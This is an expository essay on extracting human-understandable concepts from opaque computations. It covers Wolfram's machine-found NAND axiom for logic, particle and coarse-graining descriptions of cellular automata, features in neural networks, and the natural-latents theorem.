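# Extracting understandable concepts from opaque computation: machine proofs, simulations and neural-network features without human names

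## What it means to extract a concept from a computation

Extracting a concept from a computation means finding a short description of something the computation does, in terms a person can learn and reuse. This is needed because computers produce many correct results in ways that nobody can summarise. Programs that search for mathematical proofs can return hundreds of steps with no visible plan. A one-line program can generate patterns that nobody could predict by reading it. The neural networks behind image recognition and chatbots rely on internal quantities that no engineer chose. People who study automated proof and simple programs work on this problem, as do researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks operate internally.

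A computer can keep a trace, a complete record of the steps in a computation. Anyone with enough patience can check it line by line and still may not learn why the result came out as it did. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram had a computer prove that one short axiom generates all of ordinary logic. In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018), he writes that he could easily verify each step but could not say why the theorem was true. His other example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from the colours around it. With immense effort, a person could reproduce its whole evolution by hand, but Wolfram would not call that understanding. For him, understanding starts when someone can reason about the pattern at a higher level and tell other people a story about it that they can follow.

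### Names that cover many cases

Such a story needs words, and Wolfram uses water, blood and oil to explain where they come from. People notice that these are abstractly alike and begin to call them all "liquid". Someone who hears that an unfamiliar substance is a liquid can predict that it will pour and will need a container, without knowing anything about its molecules. Having the word also helps people form further ideas, such as viscosity. A concept in this sense is a reusable description that lets someone predict or reconstruct many cases from less information than the cases contain.

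This makes a concept a kind of compression, which has an exact theory. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) describe the standard measure of a digit string's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of "01" have a very short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. If a set of cases has no regularity, it cannot be compressed, so there is no concept to extract from it.

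Compression is not sufficient, though. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie understanding closely to compression, but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and does not obviously help anyone understand it.

Naming any single object is also an easy way to shorten its description. If we call a thirty-page proof "Proof A", two words stand for thirty pages. Zwirn and Delahaye mention the same trick for computations, where the fastest program for one fixed result *d* is always something like "print *d*". The saving disappears once we count the definition as part of the description. If a definition takes $D$ symbols to write and each use of the name saves $s$ symbols, then $k$ uses save $ks - D$ symbols overall. A name for a whole proof is used once and saves roughly $D$ symbols, so the net saving is about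 zero.

In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram writes that one could introduce a single primitive to represent an entire proof, but that a real mathematical abstraction has to cover many different examples. For a proof about axioms, that probably means many axiom systems. He also imagines people memorizing named chunks of a machine proof, but sees no sense in it (except as a "recreational or devotional activity") unless the chunks connect to ideas that are useful elsewhere.

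Repetition within one object, such as a lemma reused in a proof, helps a little. A lemma is an intermediate statement proved on the way to a theorem. Wolfram Science's *Proof structures* shows that once a lemma is proved, it can be used as a rule alongside the axioms, which shortens the main proof. But a proof made almost entirely of lemmas can still be obscure, as the logic proof is.

### When there is no faster route

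Some processes are even harder to shorten because they are computationally irreducible, which means that, in general, nobody can find their outcome faster than by running them. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) puts this figuratively as "there is no formula that directly gives step n". An idealised pendulum, by contrast, does have such a formula. An equation gives its position at any future time, so nobody has to follow the swings in between.

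Zwirn and Delahaye formally define a process as irreducible if every method of reaching step *n* must pass through the same states as the original process or stay close to them. They include nearby paths because otherwise a program could pass through slightly different states, correct the difference at the end, and count as a counterexample although it had saved no work. They prove that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no computation can reach its *n*th state faster than the simulation itself. Wolfram conjectured that most systems are like this.

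A program can always produce a single finite result *d* with "print *d*", so the formal notion of irreducibility applies only to an unending series of results, one for every *n*. A single finished proof is not irreducible in that sense. Wolfram concedes that searching for a proof is "a slightly different setup" from running a rule, but says the core difficulty is the same. He may be right about theorem proving in general, but we still wouldn't know whether a particular proof has a short explanation that nobody has found yet.

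An irreducible computation can also have a very short description. The entire trace of a cellular automaton follows from its rule and starting cells, which may fit on one line, but computing the trace from them takes a long time. The physicist Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which Zwirn and Delahaye discuss, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest description. A concept is useful for prediction only if it shortens the computation as well as the description.

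Irreducibility concerns the exact state of a process, so some less detailed property may still be easy to predict. Wolfram allows that people may be able to explain the features they choose to care about in a reduced, higher-level way, for instance by naming structures that recur in a cellular automaton's pattern. A more systematic method is coarse-graining, which replaces groups of small-scale states with single large-scale states so that there are fewer variables to follow. By 2025 Wolfram was calling it inevitable that irreducible processes contain "pockets of computational reducibility", though he added that the pockets may not involve anything people care about.

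### Inside a neural network

A neural network does arithmetic in a sequence of steps called layers. A network that classifies images takes in each image as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each later layer does the same, until the last one gives an answer such as "giraffe". The numbers the layers compute are the network's activations, and each position in a layer's list is a neuron. To train the network, developers run it on many examples and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. They specify this procedure but not what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

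The gap between checking and understanding is, if anything, wider for neural networks than for mathematics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move any atom at will. Researchers can read every weight to full precision and repeat every experiment, but it is still unclear how the network recognises a giraffe.

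In the textbook account, a neural network builds up concepts layer by layer. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes this for a network that classifies animals. Early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers detect eyes, ears and fur, and the last layers detect whole animals. Nobody programs in the features that the middle layers detect. They emerge because they help the network classify animals, and eyes and fur are useful for recognising both cats and dogs.

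Finding them by looking at one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that they treat as one unit of information, and often the pattern is a direction. If a layer has $d$ neurons, its activations for a given input $x$ form a point $h(x)$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a feature is an arrow $\phi$ in that space. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the strength of the feature. With only two neurons, activations of 3 and 1 and an arrow of (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. On the strong version of this view the whole representation, meaning the way the activations encode information about the input, is approximately a weighted sum of such arrows:

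$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites a well-known example, a vector that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. When researchers amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including representations spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings.

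A feature has no label until someone proposes a word or short phrase as its meaning, usually after looking at the inputs that activate it most. The label is a hypothesis. Räz discusses a network that had learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, in which researchers found a neuron for "airplane". Their method compared the image regions that most activated the neuron with regions already marked by category. But the same regions fit other descriptions, and the network may have been responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A photograph of a ribbed steel pipe might help distinguish the two readings, but more photographs of airfields would not. Choosing from a fixed list of categories adds another problem, since the best match on the list can be wrong when the right answer is not on it.

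Some of what a computation represents may have no counterpart in human vocabulary, and the literature disagrees about what to call such cases. Räz calls internal content non-conceptual if people cannot grasp it. Barez and colleagues count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description. The second usage is more convenient because it allows for unnamed concepts, which are patterns that have a measurable role in a computation but for which people have no existing word or short description.

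### Wolfram's comparison

In the 2018 essay, Wolfram suggested thinking of an image classifier as playing something like Twenty Questions, making a series of internal distinctions that eventually determine the answer. People can recognise a few of these distinctions, such as whether the image contains a lot of blue, but most are features of the world that people do not notice. He compared these to a theorem prover's lemmas, since both are "waypoints" that an automated system uses to reach a result and that people do not recognise or relate to. If certain distinctions turned out to be very common across neural networks, he wrote, people might decide to learn them and invent words for them, much as mathematicians might adopt a useful lemma.

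*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes the history of science as largely a history of changes in vocabulary. Its examples include the matrix and the eigenvalue.

A lemma is an explicit statement, so people know exactly what it asserts, but they lack a reason to find it interesting. With a feature, researchers can often measure how much it matters to the output but have no reliable account of what it represents. A label for a feature can therefore be false, whereas naming a lemma is a decision about whether it is useful.

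Wolfram reports that the number of times each theorem comes up in a large collection of mathematics papers fits a Zipf law almost perfectly, with the Central Limit Theorem in first place. Under such a law, the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one, the hundredth about a hundredth as often, and so on. He guesses that distinctions worth knowing are distributed in the same way, so learning names for a modest number of them would get us some distance but leave an infinite power-law tail.

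If a million items followed Zipf's law exactly, the 100 most used would account for about 36 per cent of all uses, the top 1,000 for 52 per cent and the top 10,000 for 68 per cent. Each tenfold increase in vocabulary would add about 16 percentage points. But the essay's evidence concerns theorems in papers that people wrote. It includes no count for the distinctions inside neural networks, and the power law is speculation for those.

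### Four tests

Whether someone has extracted a concept or only a plausible story is partly an empirical question. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points to several studies in which explanations of networks looked convincing but turned out to be incomplete or invented. Four tests apply to proofs, simulations and networks alike, and a candidate can easily pass one and fail another. For example, a zip file passes the first test but fails the last, and the label "airplane" is very easy to learn but may still be wrong.

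1. Does the concept shorten the description?
2. Does it recur elsewhere?
3. Does it predict the effect of interventions?
4. Can a person learn it and use it?

When applying the first test, we have to count the definition as well, for the reason given above. The result may also depend on the unit of measurement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation assumes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they warn that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently.

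Recurrence can mean other inputs, other proofs, or other networks that had separate training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a formula for one aspect of it, the extent to which an explanation $E$ accounts for observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ together:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, x_2, \dots \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)\cdots}$$

The value is zero when the explanation treats the cases as unrelated, and grows as the explanation links them. According to Barez and colleagues, similar patterns of computation reappear in different networks. They find less support for the stronger claim that the networks' internal representations converge, which rests on fragile similarity measures.

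An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal quantity, made to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. And it must be possible to make the network mistakenly treat an input as having the property by copying in the relevant activations from an input that does have it. A successful intervention doesn't show that the explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of the ways, or only part of the way, the model represents refusal. A similar test for a cellular automaton is to flip a cell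 and predict the large-scale changes, and for a proof, one could weaken an axiom and predict which later lemmas fail.

The fourth test depends on who is learning. Wolfram remarks that a drone would be hard to explain to someone from the Stone Age, but much easier to explain to someone from fifty years ago, who had seen helicopters and model aeroplanes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the best explanation depends on which concepts its audience already has and what the audience wants to do with it. A rough understanding may be enough to steer a model but far too little to guarantee its behaviour. The most direct evidence would come from teaching the concept to one group of people, withholding it from another, and comparing how well the two groups handle cases new to both.

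## Cellular automata and the existence of simpler large-scale descriptions

Cellular automata have no hidden parts, so they are the simplest setting for asking whether an opaque computation has a simpler description at a larger scale.

In an elementary cellular automaton the cells form a single row. Each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, and a rule gives the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ elementary rules. One of them is rule 110:

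| Three cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line is the number 110 in binary, hence the name. From one black cell with only white cells around it, the first six steps are:

```
step 0   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
step 1   0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
step 2   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
step 3   0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
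step 4   0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
step 5   0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
step 6   0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
```

At step 2, for example, the middle of the three black cells has black neighbours on both sides. This is the combination 111, so the cell turns white at step 3.

On a wider row, after more steps, a regular background appears. It repeats every 14 cells and every 7 steps, according to Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998). Small irregularities drift across this background and collide. People call these moving structures gliders, after a five-cell shape that moves one cell diagonally every four steps in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. Someone who knows a glider's speed can predict its position forty steps ahead without computing the cells in between. *Particle-Based Computation*, an online notebook by Cosma Shalizi, calls such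 explanations "a pretty standard trick" for studying cellular automata.

Finding gliders by eye is unreliable, though, because some structures are hard to see and the visible ones may have little to do with what the automaton achieves. In the 1990s, a group at the Santa Fe Institute worked on both problems using automata with a specific task.

### Automata that find a majority

The task was to decide whether a ring of 149 cells contains more black cells (ones) than white cells (zeros). Within 298 steps the ring should turn completely black if black cells were in the majority at the start, and completely white otherwise. An ordinary program would count the cells, but here there is no central controller, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of three neighbours on either side. The obvious rule, by which each cell adopts the majority colour among those seven, scored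 zero because black and white regions form and then remain side by side forever. Other researchers had proved that no two-colour rule with a fixed neighbourhood can do the task perfectly on rings of every length.

Seven cells have 128 combinations of colours, so there are $2^{128}$ possible rules, far too many to try. *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata* (Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield, 1994) and the group's later papers used a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on biological evolution, to search them. In the 1998 experiments, each run began with 100 random rules. The program scored them on 100 starting rows, kept the best 20, and filled the other 80 places by splicing together pairs of the kept rules and flipping a few entries at random. It repeated this for 100 generations.

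In 11 of the 300 runs that Crutchfield and colleagues carried out, the best rules turned nearly every row the same colour, which is right about half the time. In 280 runs, the rules turned the row one colour by default, unless it started with a long enough block of the other colour, which they then spread. Two rules of this kind scored about 65 per cent on rows of 149 cells but only 50 per cent on rows of 999, where a long block is likely to occur by chance whichever colour is in the majority. The other nine runs produced rules that used a better method. The best rule that the group analysed in detail scored 77.5 per cent on 149 cells and 72.8 per cent on 999. These tests were hard because the starting rows were random and most were close to a tie.

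### Particles

To find out how this rule worked, the group used a method that Crutchfield had developed with James Hanson. It starts by identifying regular domains, which are stretches of cells with a pattern that a small finite-state machine can recognise. The rule always turns a domain into more of the same kind of pattern. A filter then scans each row, blanks out every cell that fits a domain, and marks the places where the pattern breaks. The group calls these breaks particles when they stay compact and persist over time.

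The filter can reveal structures that are hard to see by eye. Elementary rule 18 produces a pattern that looks random, but in most of it every second cell is white and the cells between can be either colour. A row of this form always produces another, with the two sets of cells swapping roles. Filtering out this domain leaves particles that wander at random and vanish in pairs when they meet.

In the majority-finding rule the domains are easier to see. After about ten steps the ring consists of solid white, solid black and checkerboard stretches, with five kinds of lasting particle at the boundaries:

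| Particle | Left side | Right side | Cells moved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | black | white | 0 |
| γ | white | checkerboard | 1 to the left |
| μ | checkerboard | black | 1 to the right |
| η | black | checkerboard | 3 to the right |
| δ | checkerboard | white | 3 to the left |

A boundary with white on the left and black on the right is unstable. It splits at once into a γ and a μ, with a checkerboard growing between them.

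Suppose the ring has settled into one white stretch of 60 cells and one black stretch of 89. The checkerboard starts growing where white meets black. Its left edge, γ, crosses the white stretch and reaches the stationary β at step 60, before the right edge, μ, can cross the 89 black cells. The collision of γ with β produces an η, which follows μ to the right. η starts 120 cells behind μ and gains two cells per step, so it catches μ at step 120. Both particles then vanish, and the whole ring is black. (These figures ignore the width of the particles.) If the white stretch had been longer, μ would have reached β first and produced a δ, and the ring would have ended up white. The ring therefore takes the colour of the longer stretch, even though no cell counts anything.

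When there are more stretches, an η and a δ may meet, which produces a new β. If the two neighbouring stretches had $W$ white cells and $B$ black cells, the new boundary lies $2(B - W)$ cells to the right of where the checkerboard began. Its position therefore carries the result of this local comparison into a later comparison over a longer distance.

The same account explains the errors. Sometimes the first few steps misrepresent the starting row: one row with 48 per cent black cells settled into 65 cells of solid black and only 44 of solid white, so the race correctly picked black as the larger region even though the starting row was mostly white. In other cases white regions cut off islands of black before these could join up. A second rule from the search used stripes where the first had a checkerboard, and its particles crossed black stretches about twice as fast as white ones. On one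 starting row, 85 black cells lost to 64 white ones, though the first rule classified the same row correctly.

Crutchfield and colleagues also altered the patterns to test their effects. The checkerboard had first appeared in generation 8 of the search, in an ancestor of the successful rule. When they changed the rule entries that allow it to spread, that ancestor's score stayed at 50 per cent. In a descendant from generation 17, suppressing the checkerboard cut the score from 59.5 to 54 per cent. The same visible pattern therefore contributed to the result in the later automaton but not in the earlier one, although someone who had only looked at the pictures could have explained it the same way in both.

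### How well the particles predict performance

A stronger test is to discard the cells and check whether the particles alone produce the same results. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, built models to do this. They ran each automaton on 10,000 random rows until only domains and particles were left, and measured how often each particle occurred. The model then generates a random arrangement of particles with those frequencies. It calculates from their speeds which two will meet first, replaces them with whatever that collision produces, and repeats these steps until no particles remain or it reaches the time limit.

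The model ignores everything before the row has settled. It gives particles no width, makes collisions instantaneous, and allows only two particles to collide at once. Where a collision can have several outcomes, it picks one at random. Crutchfield and colleagues report these scores for the successful rule and five of its ancestors:

| Generation in which the rule arose | Real automaton (% correct) | Particle model (% correct) |
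|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 13 | 51.3 | 52.4 |
| 17 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| 18 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| 33 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| 64 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

The largest gap, 5.6 percentage points, occurs because the rule from generation 18 produces a temporary but long-lived pattern that the group had left out of its catalogue.

This is good evidence that the particles carry out most of the computation, but only on average. The model starts from randomly generated particle arrangements, so the comparison cannot show whether it fails on the same rows as the automaton. It also needs the particle frequencies, which the researchers got by running the automaton. The model explains what happens after the row has settled, but not the first dozen or so steps.

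The particle account gives a shorter description of the trace, though not of the rule, which takes only 128 bits. A trace of 298 steps on 149 cells contains about 44,000 colours, and a few particles and collisions can stand in for most of them. In *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the structure of the colliding particles limits how many different products they can have, which also limits how complicated the list of collisions can get.

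### Coarse-graining

The genetic algorithm had selected these automata for success at a task, which may explain why they contained useful structures. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether ordinary rules also have simpler large-scale descriptions, even when their detailed behaviour is computationally irreducible. They published their first results in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and a longer study in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

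Their method divides the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaces each block with a single large cell. A projection $P$ fixes the colour of the large cell for every possible block, and different blocks may get the same colour, so information is lost. If the original automaton has the rule $f_A$, the coarse-graining succeeds when some rule $f_B$ for the large cells satisfies

$$P\left(f_A^{N}(a)\right) = f_B\left(P(a)\right)$$

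for every starting row $a$. The left side runs the original automaton for $N$ steps and then projects. The right side projects first and then runs the coarse automaton for one step. If the two always agree, anyone who only wants the large-scale picture can drop the small cells at the start and never go back to them. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement, with no approximation.

Rule 146 shows how this can fail and how it can succeed. It makes a cell black (1) only if the cell and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting pattern looks random. Suppose we group the cells into pairs and call a pair black only if both its cells are black. The rows 00 11 00 and 01 11 10 then both become white, black, white. But rule 146 turns 001100 into 1001 and then 11, while it turns 011110 into 0110 and then 00. (Each row loses a cell at both ends at every step because the neighbours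 there are unknown.) The middle pair ends up black in the first case and white in the second, so no coarse rule for these pairs can determine what follows white, black, white.

Blocks of three work because, under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start. If each block is treated as one large cell, this is rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours are black. The outcome is easy to calculate because every black stretch loses one large cell from each end at each step of rule 128. A stretch of $m$ large cells has $m - 2t$ left after $t$ of these steps, until it disappears.

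The details that this projection discards strongly affect the fine pattern. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one white block of rule 146 with a different white block, the difference spread through the fine pattern without limit, but the coarse picture did not change. They call such details relevant because they affect the automaton's long-term behaviour, unlike details whose effects die out after a few steps.

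We shouldn't make too much of the success with rule 146. If the starting colours are random, a block of three cells is all black one time in eight. A large cell is black after one coarse step only if three blocks in a row are all black, which happens one time in 512. After two coarse steps, the chance of a black cell is one in 32,768. For a typical random row, the coarse law soon predicts white everywhere, which is correct but uninformative.

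Rule 184 has a coarse description that people may find more useful. The rule is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives three coarse colours. Regions with no cars are empty road, regions with two cars per pair are traffic jams, and regions with one are mostly free-flowing traffic. People already know these concepts, and the coarse rule predicts how the regions develop without tracking individual cars.

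### Why so many rules have one

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions with black and white exchanged. The researchers suspected that these 16 rules also have coarse-grainings that their computers had not searched far enough to find, but they did not know. They may have been wrong about some of the rules, since a later paper, cited in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), is titled "Irreducible elementary cellular automata found".

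Searching for projections takes a lot of computation because the number of candidates grows rapidly with block size. For projections onto two colours, there are 65,534 non-trivial possibilities with blocks of four cells and more than four billion with blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld could check every two-colour projection only up to blocks of four, and they used a different search for projections that keep more colours.

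They were surprised to succeed so often, because the condition has to hold for every combination of blocks at once. With pairs of cells alone, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-colour coarse-graining. A pair can have four colours, and among randomly chosen four-colour rules the proportion is about one in 16 million. They attribute the difference to the regularity of the rule for blocks, which contains very little information and so is more likely to have a valid projection. For blocks of four cells, the full rule takes 16,384 bits to write out, but all of them follow from the eight bits of the original rule.

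Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse-graining at a large enough scale, though this is a conjecture with experimental support. When they generated random rules with limited information content, the fraction that had a valid projection rose towards one as the information content fell. The trend remained when they allowed only projections that assigned the same number of states to each colour, to exclude the most trivial successes.

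### A universal rule

Rule 110 is the most important case because it is universal: with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as the only elementary rule with proven irreducibility, yet it has a predictable coarse-graining. The five-cell block 01010 can be present at the start, but rule 110 never produces it. If we colour that block black and every other block white, the whole coarse row is white after one step and stays white. The coarse row therefore follows rule 0, which turns every cell white.

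A program that works on 21 cells at a time could shrink its table to about 3 per cent of its full size by leaving out blocks that can never appear again. But this saves only a constant factor, and the number of steps still grows with the time we want to predict.

A universal automaton with 14 colours, by Albert and Culik, has a less trivial coarse-graining. Albert and Culik left part of the rule table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having the cell keep its present colour. By grouping cells in pairs, they found a four-colour version in which nothing ever changes. It correctly records three kinds of persistent structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them. Their 2004 paper also constructs an example that is guaranteed to have a non-trivial law. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves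 the predictable rule 128, but only because the letters never affect the digits.

These examples show that a system can be irreducible in detail yet predictable at a larger scale, and even one trivial example is enough to establish this. Israeli and Goldenfeld were responding to the idea that irreducible processes in nature might put an end to physics as a search for solvable models. That idea assumes that physicists need to predict every detail, which they rarely do. But none of these results guarantees that the coarse-grained law will describe anything people want to know. For rule 110, the proven example shows only that a certain block never comes back, not where the gliders will be or what the computation will return.

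### Natural latents

Many rules had several valid projections. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the observer chooses among the descriptions the system makes possible. Two observers could therefore understand the same system through different concepts, and it is unclear whether either could translate the other's.

The researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the choice is less free than this suggests. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, as described in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the information about a system that matters far away from it usually has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones. Whether trained neural networks learn these concepts has to be measured. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025)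 covers the narrower mathematical question of when one observer can be certain that another observer's concepts determine their own.

They consider two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$, which is a quantity an observer uses to explain them but doesn't observe directly. A natural latent has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

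Once we know $\Lambda$, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other. The second condition is redundancy:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, and $\epsilon$ is a small error. Either part alone determines $\Lambda$ almost exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and two chunks that are far apart share almost no other information.

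Their central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. If one variable accounts for everything the two parts share, and a second variable can be determined from either part alone, the first variable must contain the information in the second.

They illustrate this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and which is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent once we know it. The redundant variable is the median of a batch, which is the side that came up more often. Both batches nearly always have the same median unless the coin is almost fair. A thousand flips estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is in doubt for about 6 per cent of the range, where it is uncertain by up to one bit. This suggests an average uncertainty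 of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

The bias is a candidate for a natural latent, since each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to hold approximately for the similar case of 1,000 die rolls split into two halves, but they don't calculate the error. No finite number of flips reveals the exact bias, so redundancy requires some rounding. Coarser rounding makes the value easier to recover from either batch but leaves more of the correlation between the batches unexplained.

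To apply this to translation, suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that Bob's determines it, provided Bob's satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially explains everything it shares with $X_2$, or he might use $X_2$. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine hers alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each latent determines the other. These results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

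The proof also shows how weak "determines" can be. If Bob's latent is the raw record of the first thousand flips, it counts as containing Alice's concept, even if Bob has never thought of bias. The theorem is about information, so it does not limit how much computation the translation takes. In the same sense, the complete trace of a program contains every concept that anyone could extract from it.

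Other assumptions are also open to doubt. The observers have to agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Bob's concepts have to account for everything the two parts have in common, which everyday concepts may not do. And a natural latent need not exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Before this theorem appeared, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) had criticised gaps in the wider programme in *Natural Abstractions*. They separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. They object that several key claims lack theoretical support and that the results do not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions. The 2025 theorem partly answers the first objection but does not address the second. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of research agendas, estimates that the field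 has between one and ten full-time researchers.

Even an exact natural latent may be no simpler than the things it explains. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two copies of the same random book, the natural latent is the entire text. A similar problem arises in a cellular automaton if $X_1$ is a complete row and $X_2$ is a complete later row. The rule fixes the later row once the earlier one is known, so the two can be independent given $\Lambda$ only if $\Lambda$ determines the whole later row. The only exact natural latent is then that row itself. To get a large-scale description, such as a temperature or a traffic jam, the observers must see only part of the system or accept an approximate latent.

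## The computer proof of the shortest axiom for logic, still unexplained

Like a cellular automaton, a machine proof consists of many small steps that follow simple rules. But nobody has a general method, comparable to coarse-graining, for finding larger structure in a proof, and finding it by other means can be hard. In 2025 Wolfram published a long series of failed attempts to explain the logic proof his computer produced in 2000, and challenged other people to do better.

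### An axiom with six NANDs

In logic a statement is either true (1) or false (0). NAND, short for "not and", combines two statements and gives 0 only if both are true:

| p | q | p · q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This one operation is enough for all of basic logic. For example, p · p means "not p", and (p · q) · (p · q) means "p and q". The laws of logic, also known as Boolean algebra, are the equations that hold whatever truth values the letters have. One is commutativity, p · q = q · p.

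Wolfram's axiom is

$$((p \cdot q) \cdot r) \cdot (p \cdot ((p \cdot r) \cdot p)) = r$$

One row of the equation's truth table has p = 1, q = 0 and r = 1. In the left half, p · q is 1, and combining that with r gives 0. In the right half, p · r is 0, combining that with p gives 1, and combining p with the result gives 0. The two halves together are 0 · 0 = 1, which equals r. The other seven rows work too, so the equation is true of NAND.

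The converse is the difficult part. Suppose we forget what the dot means and assume only that it is some operation, on any collection of objects, that satisfies this equation. The theorem is that all the laws of Boolean algebra must then hold, including commutativity, although this isn't apparent from the form of the axiom.

### The search

Henry Sheffer gave three axioms for NAND in 1913, and by the late 1960s the mathematician Carew Meredith had reduced them to two, containing nine NANDs in total. Single axioms also existed, but they were long. *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (McCune, Veroff and colleagues, 2002) cites one with 105 symbols as the shortest previously known for NAND. Wolfram's axiom has 15, counting letters, dots and the equals sign.

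Wolfram found the axiom by trying every possible equation, starting with the shortest. An expression with six NANDs has seven letters. There are 132 ways to bracket it and $3^7 = 2{,}187$ ways to fill the seven places with p, q and r, which makes 288,684 candidates. He eliminated a candidate if some operation that does not obey the laws of logic also satisfied it. Commutativity fails as an axiom because "and" also satisfies it. NAND and the closely related NOR are the only operations on two values that satisfy ((p · p) · q) · (q · p) = q, but this equation fails too, because an operation on three values also satisfies it. After these tests, 25 candidates with six NANDs remained.

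Surviving the tests does not make an equation an axiom for logic. Someone still has to derive a known set of axioms from it. Wolfram did this with an automated theorem prover called Waldmeister for the axiom above and for one other:

$$(p \cdot ((r \cdot p) \cdot p)) \cdot (r \cdot (q \cdot p)) = r$$

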